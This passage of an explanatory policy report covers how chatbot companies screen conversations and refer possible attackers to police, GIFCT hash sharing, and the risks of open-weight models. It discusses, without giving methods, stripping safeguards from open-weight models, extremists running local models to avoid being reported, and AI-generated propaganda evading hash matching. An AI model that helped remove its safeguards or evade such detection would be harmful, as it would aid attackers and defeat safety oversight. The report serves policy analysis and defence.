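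British Columbia's attorney general wanted the bill to go further (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The bill could still change. In early December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Geist, in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), criticises the government for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. DLA Piper expects it will take years for all the provisions to apply.

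Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The EU's regulation on terrorist content has a similar rule for such content when it involves an imminent threat to life. Both laws clearly cover posts on a social network, but it is less clear whether the duty in the Digital Services Act extends to a private conversation with a chatbot.

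### The cost of mistakes

People may die if reviewers dismiss a real attacker, but referring someone harmless may send armed police to the home of a person who was writing a thriller or going through a mental health crisis. A user can have a ban reversed on appeal, but nobody can undo a police visit. In some countries the police may be more dangerous to the user than the user is to anyone else. Every mistaken report also takes up time that officers could have spent on a better one.

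Mistaken reports are hard to avoid because attackers are so rare, a difficulty statisticians call the base-rate problem. The security specialist Bruce Schneier gave an example in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (2006), an article about government searches of Americans' records. He imagined a system that examines a trillion events a year, such as emails, calls and purchases, to find ten real plots. Even if it missed only one plot in a thousand and wrongly flagged only one innocent event in a hundred, it would produce a billion false alarms for each real plot, or about 27 million a day. If it wrongly flagged one innocent event in a million, the police would still have about 2,750 false alarms a day, and Schneier warned that such a strict system would miss more real plots.

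A chatbot company has better evidence than a list of phone calls, because users sometimes state their intentions. It also has people review the users its software flags before it tells the police. But the rarity of attackers is still a problem. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning attacks. Suppose also that software flags 99% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else, and that reviewers then judge 95% of the flagged users correctly.

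| Stage | Users planning attacks | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the software | 99 | About 100,000 |
| Referred by the reviewers | 94 | About 5,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the people referred would be planning an attack, even though the example assumes both stages are more accurate than real ones are likely to be. Half of the referrals would be correct only if reviewers wrongly referred fewer than one in a thousand of the innocent people they assessed. Real reviewers may find this harder than the example implies, because the novelist's dialogue that misled the software may also mislead them.

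OpenAI's total of just over 200 referrals in three months suggests that its threshold is much stricter than the one in this example. A strict threshold results in fewer reports of innocent users but misses more attackers, as OpenAI's did in June 2025. Referring someone who would never have attacked is not always a mistake, though. A user who threatens a former partner, for example, may still need a visit from the police or a doctor.

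Civil-liberties groups worry that new laws will push companies to report too much. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against the Canadian bill, argues this in an Epoch Times article on the bill's rules for chatbots. A company would have to scan a vast number of lawful conversations to find the ones it must interrupt. Because it could face penalties of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, it might send doubtful cases to the police to protect itself. The police could then read private conversations that they would normally need a judge's permission to obtain. Neilson also expects people to avoid asking about terrorism, extremist ideologies or their own mental health.

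Even without the bill, OpenAI already scans conversations and makes referrals under its own rules, and a law requiring companies to publish their criteria would at least let users know what those rules are. Neilson's point about incentives is stronger. The bill would penalise a company for failing in its duties but, as he describes it, would not deter the company from reporting an innocent person. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) statement on constitutional rights lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. Such statements inform parliamentary debate and are not legal opinions on whether a bill is constitutional.

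### Who counts as a terrorist?

OpenAI's test for calling the police does not depend on a definition of terrorism, because a planned stabbing is dangerous whatever the motive. The definition matters more when a user praises a group, translates its speeches or raises money for it, since the reviewer then has to decide whether the group counts as terrorist.

Governments disagree about which groups are terrorist. The United States listed all of Hezbollah in 1997, while the EU listed only its military wing in 2013. Suppose a user in Lebanon asks a chatbot to write an appeal for a clinic that Hezbollah runs. A reviewer who follows the American list might ban the user for supporting terrorists, while one who follows the European list might see the clinic as a charity attached to a political party. A company that applies one list everywhere would be taking a side in other countries' politics, but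 if it accepts every government's list, it may end up treating peaceful opponents of a repressive government as terrorists.

Lists are also little help with people who belong to no group. Reviewers then have to decide whether the ideas themselves are extremist, which is even more contentious. In Canada, the Conservatives object to the bill's definition of hatred as content that foments "vilification and detestation". They want the definition to cover only "intense and extreme" hate speech, the standard in criminal law. The bill puts terrorist and violent extremist content in a separate category, but propaganda often fits both categories.

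Reviewers can also misunderstand language. The number 88 is a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", but it is also a lucky number in Chinese culture and can stand for the birth year 1988. A reviewer who does not know all these meanings may miss a neo-Nazi reference or see one where there is none. Slang, sarcasm and religious phrases cause similar problems, especially when the reviewer depends on a translation. O'Leary promised to adapt OpenAI's referral criteria to the Canadian context with help from Canadian experts. OpenAI would need similar help to judge a threat in Hausa in Nigeria, because fewer of its staff are likely to know the language or the local conflict.

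### Can a model do the reviewer's job?

Tests from 2025 suggest that models were unreliable judges of extremist material at the time. XGUARD's automated sorting often put extremist text in the wrong category, and the models in the Anti-Defamation League's tests also did poorly. Neither result is a good guide to the models of late 2026, because XGUARD relied on a small open model and the best current models are far more capable.

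In the evaluations OpenAI published in May 2026, its safety summaries contained some factual errors. A reviewer who read only a summary could repeat its mistakes, so in serious cases someone still needs to read the original conversation. The evaluations did not compare the model's judgement with an extremism specialist's.

A fair comparison between a model and human specialists would start with several specialists judging the same conversations separately. If they agree with one another in 80% of cases and the model agrees with them in 78%, the model does about as well as another specialist. If they agree with one another in 95% of cases, 78% is a poor result for the model. The conversations should include difficult ones in several languages, since a model could score well on obvious propaganda but fail on the cases that reach human reviewers.

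Unlike human reviewers, models can read months of messages in minutes and do not get tired or distressed by violent material. A model could also recheck every account that a company banned under its old criteria, which would be slow and expensive for people to do. Using models to find cases that reviewers should reconsider is less risky than letting models dismiss cases or contact the police on their own.

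Even a model that matched the experts could be wrong about who is dangerous, because the experts rarely find out whether they were right. When reviewers dismiss a case and nothing happens, the user may have been harmless, may have changed his mind or may still be preparing. Tumbler Ridge is an exception because the attack revealed the mistake. A model trained on the reviewers' decisions from June 2025 would have learned to ban an account like Van Rootselaar's without telling the police.

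Someone also has to choose the threshold for telling the police, which depends on how many innocent people a company is willing to report to stop one attacker. A more accurate model would reduce that number, but a person would still have to decide what number is acceptable. The choice affects people who never agreed to OpenAI's terms, including the victims of an attack and the families who live with a wrongly reported user. For now, OpenAI makes this choice for users in most of the world, and it has described its criteria only in outline.

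## What can a single company not see or control?

A company can monitor only its own service. If a person asks one company's chatbot for help, posts on another's platform and makes arrangements on a third's messaging app, each company sees only part of the activity. A developer also cannot control a model after publishing its weights, because anyone who downloads them can keep and run a copy. Both limits would remain even if the company's tests, filters and reviewers worked perfectly.

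### Fragments of the same plan

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a stadium's security checks, praises a past attacker on a video site and joins a messaging app's public channel for a banned group. Suppose too that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that each of these signs is 100 times as common among attackers as among everyone else. A company that knew of only one sign would put the odds at about 1 in 10,000, far too low to call the police. Someone who knew of all three, and could treat them as independent, would put the odds at about even:

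(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 100 × 100 × 100 = 1

The real odds would be lower, because people who are fascinated by violence may do all three without planning anything. But nobody can combine the signs without knowing that the three accounts belong to the same person. Private messages are even harder to check, and three of GIFCT's 39 members at the end of 2025 offered end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

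Extremists often divide their activities between services. *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* (Gilmour, 2026) summarises a year of meetings between investigators at GIFCT's member companies. In one pattern they discussed, a recruiter meets a potential victim on one platform and coaxes them to another, so each company sees only some of the warning signs. Some extremists also abuse children or commit other crimes, and the missing information may then be with a different safety team at the same company.

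Police and intelligence agencies can also miss terrorist misuse of AI. GNET, a research network at King's College London that GIFCT funds, published an analysis of a growing cluster of violent extremist incidents in 2025 and 2026. In nearly every incident, existing counter-terrorism monitoring had missed the attackers' use of AI.

### How companies share hashes

GIFCT's hash-sharing database helps member companies detect terrorist material that another member has already found. When a member finds such material, it adds a hash of the file to the database, with labels for the type of content and, where relevant, the group behind it. When a user uploads a file to another member's platform, that company hashes the file and checks for a match. If there is one, its staff can review the post and apply the company's own rules. The companies do not exchange user data, and a match does not automatically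 lead to removal.

GIFCT says the database holds cryptographic hashes, which find exact copies, and perceptual hashes, which find files that look alike. Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, notes in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that any change to a file produces a completely different cryptographic hash. Perceptual hashes can still match after small changes because similar pictures get similar hashes. In a simplified ten-digit version, a poster might have the hash 1011001110 and a slightly cropped copy 1011001010, which differs in one place. An unrelated picture's hash would differ in about five. The company chooses how many differences still count as a match. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures.

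GIFCT reports that at the end of 2025 the database's 2.4 million hashes represented about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and only about 200 texts. The 2019 Christchurch attack alone accounted for nearly 91,000 hashes, which suggests that many versions of one attacker's material can circulate.

AI-generated propaganda can evade the database in two ways. Software can alter a known image so much that its hash no longer counts as similar to the original's. It can also create a new image, which will match nothing in the database until somebody finds it by other means and adds its hash. If a supporter makes a new poster every day, each hash is useful only when someone reposts that poster.

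Some material is poorly suited to hashing. Thorley described audio as a gap in 2023, and it was still on GIFCT's agenda for 2026. A chatbot conversation about an attack usually produces no file that another company might encounter. The database is also mainly a defence against propaganda. About three-quarters of its behavioural labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, and 6% were for recruitment and instruction.

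Hashing works best when an attacker films the violence and others repost the video. GIFCT's board can then activate an emergency procedure that lets members add hashes of the attacker's own material. It did this twice in 2025, after stabbings in Pirkkala and near Moscow. GIFCT's *News & Updates* lists five activations between 18 September and 21 October 2026, in the Philippines, Italy, South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. The increase may reflect more filmed attacks, or it may reflect changes GIFCT made to the procedure in September 2025.

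Coverage depends on which companies take part. GIFCT's list of companies that use the database or are connecting to it includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and Discord. It omits Anthropic and TikTok, which both joined GIFCT in 2025, and Telegram, where extremists have shared prompts. Anthropic's absence probably matters least, because the database is mainly for material that users upload. No industry scheme covers the chat server that Islamic State supporters run themselves.

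Sharing hashes can also spread mistakes. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, though nearly all of that feedback agreed with the labels. A wrong entry could therefore go unchallenged for years, and the main protection against it is each company's own review. Privacy laws limit how long companies may keep the original files, so they cannot always check old entries.

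Hashes may be less private than GIFCT suggests. GIFCT states that nobody can reconstruct the original from a hash, but Thorley acknowledged signs that AI could reverse some types. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, demonstrated low-budget attacks of this kind on perceptual hashes. Their study concerned intimate photographs, where a reconstruction could do great harm. Reconstructing a propaganda poster raises little privacy concern, but footage of an attack may show its victims.

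### What GIFCT planned and what it has built

GIFCT's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (December 2025), which also contains the threat matrix, describes two tools for sharing more than hashes. The table compares these tools and a related legal agreement with what GIFCT has published since.

| Plan | Purpose | Published progress |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge hub | Track threats, share warning signs and test common scenarios | A members' portal, Compass, was in use by December 2025 |
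| Maps of movement between platforms | Trace coordinated campaigns without identifying users | Member companies were to discuss the idea in 2026; GIFCT's headlines from mid-September to 19 November announce no tool |
| New information-sharing agreement | Set terms for sharing signals other than hashes | GIFCT still described its adoption as "anticipated" in its annual report of May 2026 |

Compass provides part of the hub. GIFCT's review of the year, *2025* (2025), lists its contents as research, intelligence bulletins, guidebooks and a wiki about past attacks and the people behind them. GIFCT's descriptions of Compass do not mention the shared test scenarios, which would have let developers compare how their models handle the same threat.

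The maps are more ambitious. They would show where people first encounter a campaign, which accounts or links lead them to another service and how quickly a message spreads. GIFCT intended to begin with small trials on propaganda and recruitment. Charley G. reported that in February 2026 it assigned the maps, audio and the sharing of web addresses to a new group of technical staff from member companies. The group's task was to discuss real examples and develop ideas, which is still some way from building a system.

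Even a finished map would be limited by design, because GIFCT wants to trace campaigns without exposing personal information. The map might show that a network of accounts was moving teenagers from a game to a private channel. It would be much less useful for spotting one man who had moved from a chatbot to a messaging app, because that requires companies to link his accounts.

### A shared channel for AI misuse

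Heath's proposed intelligence channel is based on information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in one industry warn each other about threats. Developers, platforms and governments would all contribute. If one developer discovered that people were getting past its safeguards with a new method, others could test their own models against that method before the same people tried it on them.

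Heath suggests GIFCT as a possible host. GIFCT funds GNET, which published his proposal. The national security expert Rebecca Hersman has separately proposed an AI threat fusion centre. She told the Washington Examiner that the relevant information is scattered among intelligence agencies, technology companies and independent researchers.

Companies already share this kind of information about child sexual abuse. After a company acts against an abuser, it can use Lantern, a programme run by the industry's Tech Coalition, to pass on details such as the account, a web address or a pattern of behaviour. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 enrolled companies and 983,602 shared signals in 2025. These included 32,729 keywords and prompts for generative AI, so companies can feasibly exchange prompts. According to Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety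 improvements in 2025*, AI-related signals rose 17-fold in a year to 5,000.

A scheme for sharing flagged users' details between companies would be harder to run for terrorism than for child sexual abuse images. A sexual image of a child is illegal in most countries regardless of who has it, while a question about a past bombing may come from a historian. If one reviewer mistakenly flagged the historian and the developer passed their details to 30 other companies, the historian could lose access to several services. The companies would also need to agree on which groups and ideas to cover, and governments disagree about this.

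Heath's channel could avoid some of this by sharing methods without naming users. But a collection of working jailbreaks would be useful to the people it was meant to stop, so the organisers would have to vet everyone with access. A new company with few staff may find that vetting hardest to pass.

Money is another constraint. GIFCT spent about $3.2 million in 2025, of which it listed $215,588 under incident response and the hash database. Hashing is relatively cheap because computers do most of the matching, but specialists have to check whether a report of AI misuse is true and whether it applies to other companies' models.

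Small companies have the fewest resources to spare. Thorley points out that perceptual hashes take more computing power to produce, store and compare than exact ones, and someone still has to review the matches. Meeting GIFCT's membership requirements, which include a public commitment to human rights, also takes work. GIFCT helps applicants for free, and three platforms produced their first transparency reports with its help in 2025, but it also introduced compulsory membership fees that year. The working group warns that extremists look for the least prepared services, so a sharing scheme that mainly attracts large companies may push some extremists towards smaller ones.

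Marking AI-generated material could help companies connect some of the fragments they each see, without a central database. If a platform found a recruitment video with a hidden watermark from a video generator, it could alert the generator's developer, which might then find the account that made the video. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), researchers have developed new tools for marking and tracing AI-generated material, but companies use them inconsistently. People who run a model on their own computers also have no reason to leave a watermark in place.

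### Models that nobody can recall

What a company can see and stop depends on where the model runs. Some open-weight models run on a laptop, while the largest need data-centre hardware. People often use the large ones through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines for customers.

| How a person uses the model | Who may be able to see the requests | Who can cut off access |
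|---|---|---|
| A closed model on the developer's service | The developer | The developer |
| An open-weight model through an inference provider | The provider | The provider, though the user can try another |
| An open-weight model on private hardware | Only the user | Nobody outside |

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer has no account to ban and no conversation to review or refer to the police. One of the Islamic State supporters whom Broekaert and Clarke observed recommended local models because no company could report his questions to the authorities. Users can also remove the safeguards on open-weight models, and the two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's July 2026 benchmark complied with nearly every request.

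Adam Hadley, who directs that benchmark, calls these models among the most valuable developments in the field and does not want to stop their publication. Running one can be cheaper than paying a developer for every request. A hospital can use one to analyse patient records without sending them to another company. Researchers can also examine the model directly for bias and security flaws, which is harder with a closed one.

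Countries that will never build a leading model can also run an open model on their own computers, under their own laws. Officials who worry about terrorism like closed models because a company or government can withdraw access to them. A foreign ministry or hospital that depends on the same model may regard that power as a threat. The temporary US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gave other governments a practical reason to want models that the US government cannot cut off.

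How much danger a new release adds also depends on what people can already download:

added risk = risk after the release − risk from models already public

If a new model is only slightly better at planning an attack than last year's, withholding it achieves little, because nobody can withdraw last year's model. But this reasoning can justify every release in a series of small improvements, even if the last model is far more dangerous than the first. A developer would need to compare its model with a fixed earlier baseline as well as with the latest competing model.

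### Duties before and after publication

Hadley mainly proposes that developers try to remove their own safeguards before they publish a model, and report what happened. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer should restrict or cancel the release. Testing before publication matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can correct a closed model the day after finding a fault, but a corrected open-weight model does not replace the copies people already have.

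A developer can stage a release by offering the model through its own service first, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights later. This would reveal some common abuses, but users who fear monitoring may wait until they can download the model. Staged release also delays access for hospitals, researchers and governments that need to run the model themselves.

Hadley would extend responsibility to the companies between the developer and the user, including the websites that distribute models and the inference providers that run them. He wants providers to make proportionate checks on customers who run altered models at scale. These checks are most promising for the largest models, because their users are likely to need a provider. Checking who rents large amounts of computing capacity is also less intrusive than reading every request.

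These duties have gaps. Copies of an altered model can remain after a website deletes it, and a provider in a country with weak rules could offer one to anyone with an account. People can run small models on their own computers without a provider. Some researchers need altered models for legitimate safety work, so a provider would have to distinguish them from dangerous customers, and a small provider may have nobody qualified to do that.

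A staged release can leave little time before a model's weights become public, as happened with Kimi K3. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI (unrelated to the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot), released the model on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Four days before the weights were published, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a joint assessment. In their tests, the model reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack exercise on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits.

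That assessment concerned cyberattacks, so it doesn't show how Kimi K3 responds to someone planning a bombing or writing recruitment material. Hadley wrote that summer that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of whether the model's safeguards withstand attempts to remove them. He estimates that a competent team could run such a test in a few weeks, which is longer than the 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights.
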